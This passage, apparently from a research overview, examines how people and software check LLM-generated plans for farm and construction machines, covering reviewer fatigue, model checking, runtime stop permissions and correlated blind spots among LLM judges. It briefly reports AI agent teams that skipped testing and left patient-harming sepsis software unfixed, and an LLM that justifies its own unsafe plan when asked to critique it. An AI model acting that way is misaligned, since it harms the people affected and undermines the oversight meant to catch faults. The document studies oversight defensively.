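Each person worked through eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball award winners were born. For each question they received a plan drawn as a task graph, which might contain errors. They had to correct the graph, run it and hand in an answer. For half of the questions, basic tools let them edit single boxes and arrows or send a comment about the whole plan. For the other half, they could also have the LLM rewrite a selected part of the graph, or merge and split tasks.

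The experts got 71% of the answers right with the basic tools and 63% with the advanced ones. That is a difference of four answers out of 52 in each condition, so the advanced tools may have done no harm, but they didn't produce the improvement the researchers expected. About a third of all the answers were wrong, even though the experts had reason to suspect every plan and could run it and look at the intermediate results. Some of those errors may have come from a failed web search or a botched repair rather than an overlooked fault, so the error rate isn't a pure measure of detection.

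They also took about eight minutes per question. At that pace, a supervisor whose machines each need two new plans an hour could serve three machines. This estimate is low because the eight minutes include repairs and test runs, but it makes the two-minute review in the earlier capacity example look optimistic.

Early on, the participants recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results, but in the second half of the session they began to accept answers that looked plausible. They also rated their trust in the LLM's merging and splitting at 5.5 out of 7, well above their rating for LLM answers in general. He, Kim and colleagues call this combination a "trust-fatigue paradox". The two ratings concern different things, so they don't prove that trust grew. The researchers describe the decline in checking but don't count the skipped checks. Still, the decline appeared in sessions of 70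 to 171 minutes, no longer than a short morning on a building site.

### Vigilance, complacency and rare faults

Long before AI planners existed, psychologists measured this kind of decline in vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals over a long period. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the few times it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that. Spending an afternoon watching trucks that rarely go wrong is rather similar, though reading a plan is less monotonous.

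Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right, and it can affect someone who is wide awake. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the people were supposed to catch. They caught 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept switching between high and low. The difference disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job.

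People tend to stop checking a planner that performs at the same steady level every day, and the problem is worse for a foreman who approves plans between phone calls. The hasty approvals in the Nottingham game fit this pattern, since the coordinators were also tracking the cloud and answering messages.

People miss things more often when they are rare, even in short sessions. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Faulty plans from AI planners are becoming rarer too. When He, Kim and colleagues had three OpenAI models write 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced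 five. Most of the faults were broken links between tasks or mismatched inputs and outputs, with the overall logic intact, so they were also easy to skim over.

If the miss rates for pictures applied to plans, which is a big assumption, the better planner would still be much safer. If half of the plans had faults and the reviewer missed 7% of the faulty ones, 3.5% of all plans would go through with a fault. If 1% had faults and the reviewer missed 30% of those, only 0.3% would. But the reviewer would have to read about a hundred plans for each faulty one, and would have a 70% chance of catching it.

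### Supervising a sprayer from a desk

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Someone who isn't tired or complacent can still lose it if the screen doesn't show enough. Researchers at the University of Manitoba have studied this with simulated farm machines.

Nunoo (2025), in *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, had 20 people supervise a crop sprayer, which pulls a tank and a long boom of nozzles across a field. The screen showed tank levels, flow rates, boom height and nozzle state, and an indicator turned from green to red when something went wrong. Each person did two trials of about ten minutes, and each trial had eight faults, such as a blocked nozzle or a low tank. In one trial, two extra screens showed video of the left and right sides of the boom.

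| Display | Faults correctly identified | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators only | 126 of 160 (79%) | 2.9 seconds |
| Indicators and video | 150 of 160 (94%) | 3.0 seconds |

Without the video, people reacted just as quickly but were more than three times as likely to misidentify the fault. They noticed that something had happened but were less sure what it was. Most liked the video, although three-quarters would have preferred to call it up when they needed it, and a quarter felt it reduced their understanding.

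These are by far the best detection figures for any supervisor in these experiments, but the task was also by far the easiest. A fault appeared in red about every 75 seconds. None of the 20 participants had any farming experience. Nunoo doesn't report false alarms, so we can't tell how often people clicked on a sprayer that was working properly. All the faults were also in the machine. If a planner sent the sprayer to the wrong field, or left out the instruction to stop near a stream, every indicator would stay green.

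Other Manitoba experiments looked at how to get a supervisor's attention. Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann (2025), in *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines*, had 25 people sit in a tractor cab and search the internet on one screen while a sprayer simulation ran on another. In a quiet cab, people responded faster to a light combined with a vibration than to a light combined with a sound. With tractor noise playing, there was no significant difference. The advantage of vibration may not be very robust, since Ezeagba's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, reports that people without farming experience responded faster to the light with the sound.

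Unusually, the thesis also tested people with farming experience. With light and sound, they correctly judged what a warning implied for the near future 86.7% of the time, slightly less often than the comparison groups, but the difference wasn't significant. So there is no sign here that farming experience helps people interpret warnings. Knowing the land might matter more for judging a plan than for reading a warning light.

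Farm research has also tested whether people can help robots recognise targets. Bechar and Edan (2003), in *Human-Robot Collaboration for Improved Target Recognition of Agricultural Robots*, compared people, software and combinations of the two at finding melons in images. A person and the software together found 4% more than the person alone and 14% more than the software alone, and took about 20% less time than the person alone. This is a good division of labour, but it is easier to supervise than planning, because anyone can see a missed melon in the image, while a missing step does not appear in the plan.

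None of these experiments measured how often construction or farm staff detect a faulty AI plan, so any detection rate quoted for foremen reading an LLM's action sequence is a guess. The people who reviewed AI plans were crowd workers, game players and laboratory researchers, while the people who supervised farm machines were responding to faults and warnings. Research on robot supervision more broadly leaves the same gap. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) recruited 27 people with different levels of robotics expertise, but asked them to decide when to redirect a robot that was already exploring a simulated tunnel.

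### What might help reviewers

The evidence most directly supports better displays. The sprayer video raised correct identification by 15 percentage points, probably because it gave people evidence that the indicators lacked. The advanced tools in the task graph experiment made changes easier but added no evidence about whether the plan was right, and the answers didn't improve. For a site planner, this suggests paying for a map of the truck's route before paying for better tools to edit the graph. But displays need some care in their design, and people's preferences are an uncertain guide. In *The influence of camera placement on the situation awareness* (2021), people supervising a farm machine preferred a camera two metres up for seeing the field and one at 1.5 metres for interpreting what they saw.

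Seeded faults are deliberate errors that managers slip in among the real work. Airport security does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of pictures in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. Seeded faults would also give a site a running estimate of its detection rate, which it currently lacks. A planted fault could slip through and reach a real excavator, so the software would have to remove it after the review, whatever the foreman decided.

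Another remedy makes people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose low-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some versions required people to commit to their own choice first, or made them wait for the advice. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who received it right away with an explanation, but they disliked the versions that helped them most. Before opening the LLM's plan, a foreman could similarly write down which machine has to wait for which. That would make a missing wait much easier to notice, but it would take some of the time the planner was supposed to save, and a foreman in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

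None of these experiments directly tested whether fewer but harder reviews would catch more bad plans. The engine gauge experiment indirectly supports the idea, because people stopped missing faults when they had nothing else to do. A site could have someone read only the plans with irreversible steps, away from the radio and without a queue of other plans. But these plans might be no more likely than the rest to contain a fault. The reviewer would then have more time for each one but just as little reason to expect a mistake.

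## Automatic checkers compared with human reviewers

A program applies the same rules to every plan, whereas human reviewers can tire or come to trust the planner. Some researchers therefore want software to do the checking. The most complete automatic checker for farm robots comes from Zuzuárregui and Carpin, whose earlier orchard planner checked a mission's format but not its meaning. Their June 2026 paper, *As You Wish*, adds a check of the meaning that can run without a person.

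### Writing the job down twice

The system obtains two descriptions of each job and tests one against the other:

1. The user types a request. Software sends it, with a list of the robot's actions and a map of the farm, to two separate agents that both run Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. One writes the mission file. The other writes a specification, a logical formula that any correct mission has to satisfy.
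2. The agents compare how many tasks each found in the request, and nothing else. In early experiments, sharing even trivial information biased them towards each other's answers.
3. A program called Spot works out which runs the formula allows and lists a few of them as examples.
4. An arbiter, who may be a person or another LLM, compares these sample runs with the request. If the arbiter rejects them, the second agent rewrites the formula.
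5. SPIN, a model checker, tests the mission against the approved formula. If the mission violates it, the first agent rewrites the mission.
6. A mission that passes goes to the robot. In the experiments, each mission had a limit of ten retries across all the steps.

The formula uses linear temporal logic, which adds time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). X p means that p is true at the next step, F p that it is true now or at some later step, and p U q that p stays true until q becomes true. Zuzuárregui and Carpin give the example of a robot that must drive to the northernmost tree and take a temperature reading. If the reading is below 30°C, it should take a CO₂ reading, and otherwise a thermal picture. The second agent wrote:

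moveToNorthMostTree ∧ X(takeTempReading ∧ X((temp < 30 ∧ X takeCO2Reading) ∨ (temp ≥ 30 ∧ X takeThermalPic)))

Each X moves one step forward. The robot drives to the tree, takes the temperature, and must then follow the branch that matches the reading. If the mission file had the branches swapped, SPIN would find the mistake because it tries both cold and warm readings. A farmer who tested the mission on a warm afternoon would see only one branch.

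A model checker searches every possible run of a plan for one that violates a stated rule. This is most useful when several machines move at once. Take the foreman's plan without "excavator at rest" in line 5. From top to bottom the list still looks safe, but nothing makes line 5 wait for line 4. A model checker would try both orders and find the one in which the truck pulls away under the bucket. The rule it would need is

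G(truck moving → excavator at rest),

where G means "always".

The search takes a lot of computation on large jobs. Twenty independent true-or-false flags can combine in about a million ways, and forty in about a trillion. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, model checking becomes intractable as plans get longer and use more terms.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin leave out the operator G ("always") and restrict the second agent to "co-safe" formulas, which a run can satisfy in a finite number of steps. This suits missions that end, but once a run has satisfied a co-safe formula, nothing later can violate it. A robot that took its thermal picture and then drove into the neighbour's orchard would still satisfy the temperature formula. Comparing task counts might catch the extra step, but only if the two agents' totals differed. The method is therefore better suited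 to finding missing steps than unwanted ones.

### Seventy trials with no person

The researchers ran 14 requests five times each. Ten were either explicit, with figures such as "less than 30°C", or implicit, with words such as "low". The other four came from farmers who grow Asian vegetables.

| Requests | Successful trials | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
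| Implicit | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 63 of 70 | 16 | 10 |

A conflict means the arbiter rejected the sample runs or SPIN found a violation. A trial succeeded if the models agreed, SPIN passed the mission and the mission did what the user wanted.

OpenAI's GPT-5 was the arbiter every time, so we can't tell from the 90% success rate whether a person would have done the job better or worse. The study also included no runs without checking, so we don't know how many of the 63 missions would have been right anyway.

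Some of the ten resolved conflicts may also have come from errors in the checker's formula rather than in the mission. When the arbiter rejects the sample runs, the system treats the formula as wrong and leaves the mission unchanged. In one case, a request for two CO₂ readings "of two trees next to each other" was ambiguous, and the second agent used an interpretation that the arbiter rejected, then rewrote its formula. The mission file may have been right from the start.

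The failures are also hard to interpret. One implicit request with nested conditions failed three times but produced only two conflicts, so at least one failure had no recorded conflict. The agents may never have agreed on the number of tasks, in which case the robot would not have been sent out, or all the models may have approved a wrong mission, which would be much worse. The published figures don't show which happened.

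### The 300-foot row

One farmer asked the robot to plant 300 feet of long beans, skip a row and plant Chinese bittermelon. The 300 feet was a rough estimate of the length of the field, which measured about 285 by 275 feet. The plan matched the request, and all five trials counted as successes, with no conflicts. In the real field, the plan would have taken the robot at least 15 feet past the edge. Zuzuárregui and Carpin report this as a limitation and call the resulting position potentially dangerous. If these five trials counted as failures, the number of successes would drop to 58 of 70.

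Better language models wouldn't fix this. The system derives both the mission and the formula from the farmer's request, then checks whether the mission satisfies the formula. If both agents interpret the request perfectly, the mission passes even when the request is wrong. The models were given the field's true dimensions, but the arbiter's task was to decide whether the sample runs matched the request, and they did.

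A human arbiter might not have done better, especially if the arbiter was the farmer. Someone who believes the field is 300 feet long has no reason to reject a 300-foot row, and a list of actions doesn't show where the field ends. This is a guess, since nobody tried it, but the person who made the request seems to be the wrong person to check for this kind of fault.

A boundary rule catches it easily because the rule comes from a survey of the field rather than from the request. If the row starts x feet from one end of the longer side, it fits only if x + 300 ≤ 285. No starting point inside the field satisfies that, so the program can reject the row without any information about beans.

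A working version would also have to add up relative movements, such as "forward 300 feet", to get positions on a map. It should check the whole path between two points, because in an L-shaped field a straight line between two corners can cross someone else's land. It would need a margin for the seeder's width, the turn at the end of the row and GPS errors.

Temporal logic could express the same rule, even without G, as "inside the field U mission finished". But someone would have to add it to every specification, because the second agent specified only what the farmer had asked for, and the mission model would have to track positions.

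When software detects the fault, it can stop the mission and show the distance available, but the farmer has to choose how to fix the plan. The farmer probably wanted a row as long as the field, but might have wanted 300 feet of beans, which would take two rows.

### Rules that don't come from the request

Drone software already uses boundary rules like this. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a server that checks a whole mission against the server's own boundary before uploading it. A boundary in the drone's firmware can be switched off or missing without warning. *PEACE* (2026) applies a similar geometric check to each movement command during flight.

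But even simple rules can be coded incorrectly. The server's developers found that their code had mixed up different ways of measuring altitude. On five occasions, this turned an instruction to fly 20 metres above the starting point into a command to fly underground. A boundary in feet and a plan in metres could cause a similar error on a farm.

Schema checks test whether a plan has the right form. *SPIN* (2026), an industrial planning system unrelated to the model checker, requires every step to list a task, an agent, its dependencies and an expected output. It rejects plans with unknown agents, gaps in the step numbering, or steps that depend on themselves or on later steps. The last rule prevents circular dependencies. But "None" is a valid entry for dependencies, so a plan passes even if it doesn't make the truck wait for the excavator.

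Feasibility checks go further and test whether each action is possible when its turn comes. *SAGE* (2026) does this for simulated household robots with about 250 lines of hand-written rules, one of which is that a robot can't put something in a container it hasn't opened. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) steps through the whole plan before the robot moves. Its software tracks where the robot is, what it is holding, which objects are hot or sharp, and how far away people are. It tests every state against the safety conditions and rejects the plan if repeated repairs don't help. On a site, this would need the distance to each person to still be accurate when the machine gets there.

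An automatic checker can confirm that an action is possible, but the action may still be a bad one. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a block-building game in which a checker made sure each piece was available, fitted in the workspace, didn't overlap another piece and had support underneath. All five participants finished the game with LLM-based robots. Another robot, trained by trial and error, was also limited to possible moves, but its moves made little sense to the participants, and four of the five gave up on it in frustration.

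### A gate for a whole fleet

The most relevant test for construction is a simulation by Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*. In it, any module, including an LLM, can propose an assignment or a repair, but the proposal takes effect only if it passes six checks, which cover task dependencies, robot abilities, energy, timing, shared resources and the limits of a repair.

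Each check is a fixed rule. The battery must have enough charge left for the trip, the task and a reserve. Two bookings for a shared resource clash if the later one starts before the earlier one ends. If one truck is booked at the loading point from 10:00 to 10:08, the software rejects a second truck's booking from 10:05 to 10:12.

Tang and colleagues ran 30 simulated remote construction missions, each with 12 robots and about 200 tasks. With the verifier, no assignments broke the rules. Without it, an average of 26.7 per mission did, although the number varied greatly between missions. The verifier enforces the same kind of rules that the researchers used to count violations, so the zero is less informative than the 26.7, which measures how much there was to catch. The 26.7 isn't an LLM's error rate, because a formula for travel and energy, not an LLM, scored the assignments in this benchmark.

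The verifier barely affected how much work got done. After a deduction for rule violations, completion was 92.1% with the verifier and 90.2% without it. Checking took most of the computing time, about 16 of 18 seconds per mission in one set of runs. With 20 robots and 330 tasks, the total rose to about two and a half minutes, still far less than a foreman would need to read the same assignments.

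Tang and colleagues say that the guarantee covers only the rules in the software, and only if the data about the site are accurate. If a robot has less charge than its record shows, the energy check will approve a trip the robot can't finish. If the record understates the charge, the software will reject a trip the robot could have made. The farm and construction experiments give no rate for such false alarms. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI for physical machines, cites a finding from software agents that blocking unsafe actions can also stop the task from being completed.

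Different checks also find different faults. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) tested two kinds of check on drone missions written by an LLM, and allowed up to three rewrites. Checks of the program can find commands that don't exist or a missing return leg. Checks of the simulated flight can find a drone heading through an obstacle or missing part of its search area. With no checks, 34% of the runs succeeded. Program checks alone raised this to 44%, flight checks alone to 56%, and both together to 88%. If the rewrites run out, the software hands the mission to a person.

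Construction has one tested example of a rule catching a mistake in human input. Site schedules mark some zones as forbidden and others as merely to be avoided, and a manager may give a dangerous zone the milder label. Ali Pour and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the schedule's hazard notes with rules drawn from US safety regulations, such as keeping away from unprotected edges. If the hazard score reached 0.7 out of 1, the software treated the zone as forbidden. In their tests, the system rejected hazardous requests that the wrong labels would have allowed. The LLM can only make a label stricter, so its mistakes can't open a zone that the manager has marked forbidden. But if the manager also left out the hazard note, the LLM would have little information for judging the danger.

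### People are needed to check the rules, but find them hard to read

A checker is reliable only if its specification is complete and correct. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which describes a system that checks robot plans while an LLM is writing them, says the guarantee doesn't cover omissions in the symbolic model. A person still has to notice when a rule is missing or wrong.

The closest thing to a direct comparison between human reviewers and automatic checkers comes from programming. In *AuXSpec* (2026), an expert compared 300 formal program specifications with their plain-language descriptions. Of the 22 specifications confirmed to contain errors, the expert had found 21 and a mathematical proof had exposed the other. Proofs can miss such errors because they test whether a program meets its specification, and they succeed if both contain the same mistake. Nobody knows how many errors remained,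 so 21 out of 22 isn't a detection rate. The reviewer was also one of the paper's authors and knew the formal language, while a foreman would be less familiar with it and have less patience for checking 300 specifications.

Most people are bad at checking formal specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic rules were valid, meaning that they would always let a team win capture the flag. People were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People tended to answer "valid", so they were worst at spotting rules that could lead to a loss, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

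The sample runs in *As You Wish* are a sensible answer to this problem, because a farmer can read "take the temperature, find it low, take a CO₂ reading" without knowing any logic. But a few samples may miss a faulty run. If a formula allows eight different runs, one of them is wrong, and Spot picks three at random, the arbiter has a 37.5% chance of seeing the wrong one. For branching missions, it would make sense to show one run for every branch. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* mentions a study with 12 people in which model checking improved the quality of their plans and their satisfaction. People and checkers may therefore work well together, although such a small study is limited evidence for building sites.

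### AI checkers that miss the same things

If specifications are hard for people to check, another LLM could check them. GPT-5 did this in the farm trials, and Zuzuárregui and Carpin chose a different company's model to avoid bias. This precaution is reasonable, but it may give less protection than it appears to.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was ρ = 0.56. For n judges, the effective number of independent ones is

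n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4.

Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar problem, with nine models from seven families providing only two effective votes.

Suppose two plan checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses were independent, 4% of faults would get past both. With a correlation of 0.56, the share would be 0.2² + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 13%. That correlation comes from comparing written answers, and nobody knows the correlation for site plans. Still, a manager who multiplies the two miss rates will probably underestimate how many faults get past both checkers.

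A second model can still help, though many errors remain undetected. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the stronger of the outside models, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from using two different models. The figures need some caution because this is a single-author study and Song had to exclude some records of doubtful origin.

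The information a checker has may matter more than the size of its model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one couldn't make up for a missing source document. A site should therefore give its checker the current map before paying for a bigger model. But the 300-foot row shows that the map isn't enough if the checker is asked only whether the plan matches the request.

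An LLM that reviews its own plan is an even weaker safeguard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that a model that writes an unsafe plan can justify the plan when asked to criticise it. The paper also describes a separate LLM critic that found up to 90% of the faults in a set of plans without raising false alarms. But a separate agent may know no more than the planner, as with Naderi and colleagues' editor.

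### Nobody's job

Adding more AI reviewers can also change how the agents behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine (a manager and eight programmers). One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch nearly every case and keep costs down, but couldn't fully achieve both.

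With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two other models. The teams were less likely to test the finished system, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the explanation was less clear.

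Peer review didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. They got the best results by putting one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements first.

All the agents were Claude models, and none planned work for machines, so this is weak evidence about building sites. But the failure seems similar to the 300-foot row. Each farm agent did its own job, and none was assigned to check whether the row would fit in the field. The cause was different, since the farm agents weren't leaving the problem to one another, but the same remedy might work. One checker should be responsible for the whole plan, with a written list of site rules and the authority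 to stop the mission.

### Which faults to give to software and which to people

No experiment has compared what an automatic checker and a human reviewer each miss in the same set of robot plans. Any division of work between them is therefore partly a judgement, and the last column below shows how much of that division is based on tests.

| Fault | Software's part | Person's part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
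| Bad format or unknown command | Schema check, then an automatic retry | Step in if retries fail | Tested on orchard missions, where one retry always fixed the format |
| Impossible action, such as a trip beyond the battery's range | Feasibility rules | Keep the site data accurate | Software's part tested in simulation by Tang and colleagues |
| Missing wait between machines | Model checker with a standing rule for those machines | A machine operator helps write the rule | Inferred for plans written by LLMs |
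| Missing step or wrong order | Test against a separately written specification | Read sample runs | Software's part tested in *As You Wish*, person's part inferred |
| Misread intent | Show the different meanings of an ambiguous request | The user picks one | Inferred |
| Position outside the field | Boundary rule | Decide what to do instead | Inferred for farms, though the arithmetic is certain |
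| Dangerous zone with a mild label | Safety rules that can only make the label stricter | Write full hazard notes | Software's part tested by Ali Pour and colleagues |
| Hazard that is on no map | None before dispatch | Someone who has walked the ground reads the plan | Inferred |

The software should probably check plans first, so that the foreman doesn't spend time on faults a program can find in seconds. The plans that reach the foreman will then contain fewer faults, but those faults will be ones that no rule describes, and their label, such as "verified", may persuade the foreman that there is nothing left to find. It would be safer for the screen to list what the software did not check, such as whether this is the right tip or whether anyone has dug a trench since the last survey.

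Checking a plan beforehand doesn't remove the need to monitor the machines as they carry it out. For software agents in *Soteria* (2026), verifying plans beforehand reduced rule violations only from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another. Violations fell to zero only with enforcement during the run.

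## Watching and stopping machines after approval

A plan that was safe when the foreman approved it can become dangerous before a machine carries it out. For example, the foreman may approve a loading job at nine o'clock, but the truck is busy elsewhere until half past. In that half hour, someone may dig a trench across the truck's route. The site manager may close the tip, withdrawing permission for a step still in the plan. The excavator's arm may sag a little from the pose the software used to calculate its movements, so the same commands would move the bucket along a slightly different path.

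If someone digs a trench after the nine o'clock approval, the approval is out of date, and a more careful reading of the plan at nine wouldn't have helped. In the puddle test, the hazard existed before the truck set off, so a better screen could have revealed it.

### From approval to motion

Between approval and dispatch, a supervisor needs to see what has changed on the site and be able to cancel the approval. At dispatch, the supervisor needs to know whether the machine is still where the plan assumes it is. Once the machine moves, only a live view and a direct stop command are of much use. *AgriSense* (2026), a supervision app for a robot in a virtual greenhouse, doesn't run in real time and treats the operator's inputs as high-level requests instead of motor commands. It would work for changing the next day's inspection round but not for stopping a moving arm.

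Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, describe software that covers the whole period for an excavator:

1. The operator sets out where the excavator may dump, what it may do and within what limits. For each approved action, the software calculates the exact movement, checks that the machine can perform it, and issues a "lease". This is a single-use permission with an expiry time, valid only for that movement, from that starting pose, under the current site rules.
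2. At dispatch, the software checks that the lease is still valid, that the operator hasn't withdrawn permission, and that the arm is close enough to its starting pose.
3. During the movement, the software checks the permission and the position of the arm every 10 milliseconds. If the permission has gone or the arm has strayed too far, it stops the arm.
4. The excavator needs a new lease before it can resume.

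"Close enough" means that every joint *j* satisfies

|u_j − u_j*| ≤ ρ,

where u_j is the measured angle, u_j* is the planned angle and ρ is the tolerance, which came to between 5.5 and 6.6 degrees. Some tolerance is essential. In the tests, the excavator held a full bucket for about a second between approval and dispatch, and its joints drifted by up to a fifth of a degree. All 52 of these delayed dispatches involved some drift, so a rule that demanded an exact match would have blocked every one. The tolerance covers only the joints, because the excavator's base stayed still. A machine that had slid or sunk into soft ground would need another check.

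### An excavator whose dumping area closes

Heydari Shahna and colleagues simulated a 30-tonne excavator moving loads of 1.0 to 1.7 tonnes in four cases with different soils and digging depths. In one test, the dumping area closed half a second after approval, just before dispatch. Versions of the software that didn't recheck the permission at dispatch dropped the full load into the closed area. The complete version held the load until the area reopened.

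In another test, the area closed at ten different moments after dispatch in each case. The excavator swung its load towards the area, then began to dump 11.3 seconds after dispatch. The table shows the worst result for each method.

| Method | Soil in closed area, closure before dumping | Soil in closed area, closure during dumping | Time to settle after a stop in mid-swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checked only at dispatch | 1.23 m³ | 1.23 m³ | No stop |
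| Continuous checks, arm frozen | None | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 seconds |
| Continuous checks, planned stop | None | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 seconds |

A check at dispatch cannot protect against anything that happens afterwards, so if an area closed after dispatch, the whole load could still fall there. Continuous checks prevented this completely if the area closed before dumping began, but could only limit how much soil fell there if it closed during dumping.

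Freezing the arm means ordering every joint to hold its current position at once. An arm that is swinging a tonne of soil can't do that. It overshot and swung back by as much as 25 degrees, and its motor ran at full power for up to 3.2 seconds. The planned stop instead follows a smooth curve for each joint,

u(τ) = c₀ + c₁τ + c₂τ² + c₃τ³ + c₄τ⁴ + c₅τ⁵,

where τ is the time since the stop began. The six coefficients match the joint's position, speed and acceleration at the start and bring it to rest at a chosen position. The software tries durations from half a second to eight seconds and takes the shortest that passes its checks. It also curls the bucket back to keep the soil in. Without the curl, up to 0.51 m³ fell in the closed area instead of 0.33.

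The planned stop is much easier on the machine, but the arm could travel another 33 degrees before coming to rest, which is 4.6 metres for a bucket eight metres from the centre. That distance matters a great deal if someone is standing in the way, but hardly at all if the only problem is a closed dumping area. Freezing the arm also spilled slightly less soil during dumping than the planned stop did. It might therefore make sense to freeze the arm during dumping and use the planned stop during swinging, though Heydari Shahna and colleagues didn't test that combination.

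All of these results come from simulation, and the simulated excavator stood still while the software calculated each planned stop. The calculation typically took 0.14 seconds, during which a real arm would keep swinging and a real bucket would keep emptying. The delay is short compared with the stop itself, but a real controller would have to plan from where the arm would be when the calculation finished. The software made no needless stops in 112 supervised runs, but worn hydraulics and noisy sensors would probably cause some on a real machine.

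A bigger gap is that the test didn't require anyone to decide to close the area. Timing started when the permission was withdrawn, but on a site someone must first see a reason to withdraw it.

### A crane that pauses for people

Software can do some of this noticing. *Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates* (Xiao, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested automatic pauses on a full-size mobile crane lifting 2,400 kg concrete blocks onto a retaining wall. Image software raised a warning whenever it detected a person in the picture. ChatGPT 5 then judged whether the person was inside the work area. If so, the crane paused until the person left.

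The crane paused two to three seconds after someone appeared in the work area. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers 2.8 to 4.2 metres in that time, so the edge of the work area should be at least that far from the load. A pause also leaves the block hanging, and anyone underneath it is still in danger.

Xiao and colleagues report an 83% success rate over 35 lifts, but this measures how accurately the crane placed the blocks. In the six failures, the block was one to three centimetres out of place. They don't report how many times people entered the work area or how often ChatGPT 5 misjudged those people's positions, so the trials give no detection or false alarm rate.

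The arrangement reduces false alarms because the crane can continue when a person in the picture is a safe distance away. But it lets the LLM cancel a warning, whereas the LLM in Ali Pour and colleagues' navigation system could only make safety labels stricter. If the crane's LLM cancels a warning by mistake, a heavy load could keep moving near a person. Professional crane operators also watched the lifts and could intervene at any time, which seems essential until someone has measured how often the LLM makes this mistake.

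### Questioning and changing a running plan

Supervisors have more time to act if they know what a machine is about to do. In CANOPIES, an EU project on robots for table-grape vineyards, Argenziano, Umili and colleagues (*Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, 2025) let people question a robot while it worked. They gave GPT-4o the robot's plan and a formal description of the vineyard, so a farmer could ask, for example, "What is your next action and why?"

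The researchers asked 30 questions each about the present, the past and the future. Another copy of GPT-4o turned each answer into a list of facts, and the researchers compared those facts with the plan.

| Question | Stated facts that were true | True facts that the answer included |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing now? | 99% | 67% |
| What did you do so far? | 96% | 80% |
| What are you going to do next? | 88% | 58% |

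Answers about the future are the most useful for preventing harm, but they were the least reliable. About one stated fact in eight was wrong, and accuracy fell for predictions further into the future. Many of the omissions were probably harmless, since a good answer leaves out trivial details, but the score gives a missing detail about a gate the same weight as one about a person.

Argenziano and colleagues compared the answers with the plan, so they tested how well GPT-4o could report the plan, not whether the robot was following it. If the robot had strayed, GPT-4o might still describe the plan correctly but get the robot's position wrong. A trial with seven expert farmers in a simulated vineyard had similar results, but the researchers left a full user study for later. A newer model would probably answer more accurately, but nobody has yet shown that the answers help a supervisor catch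 a mistake.

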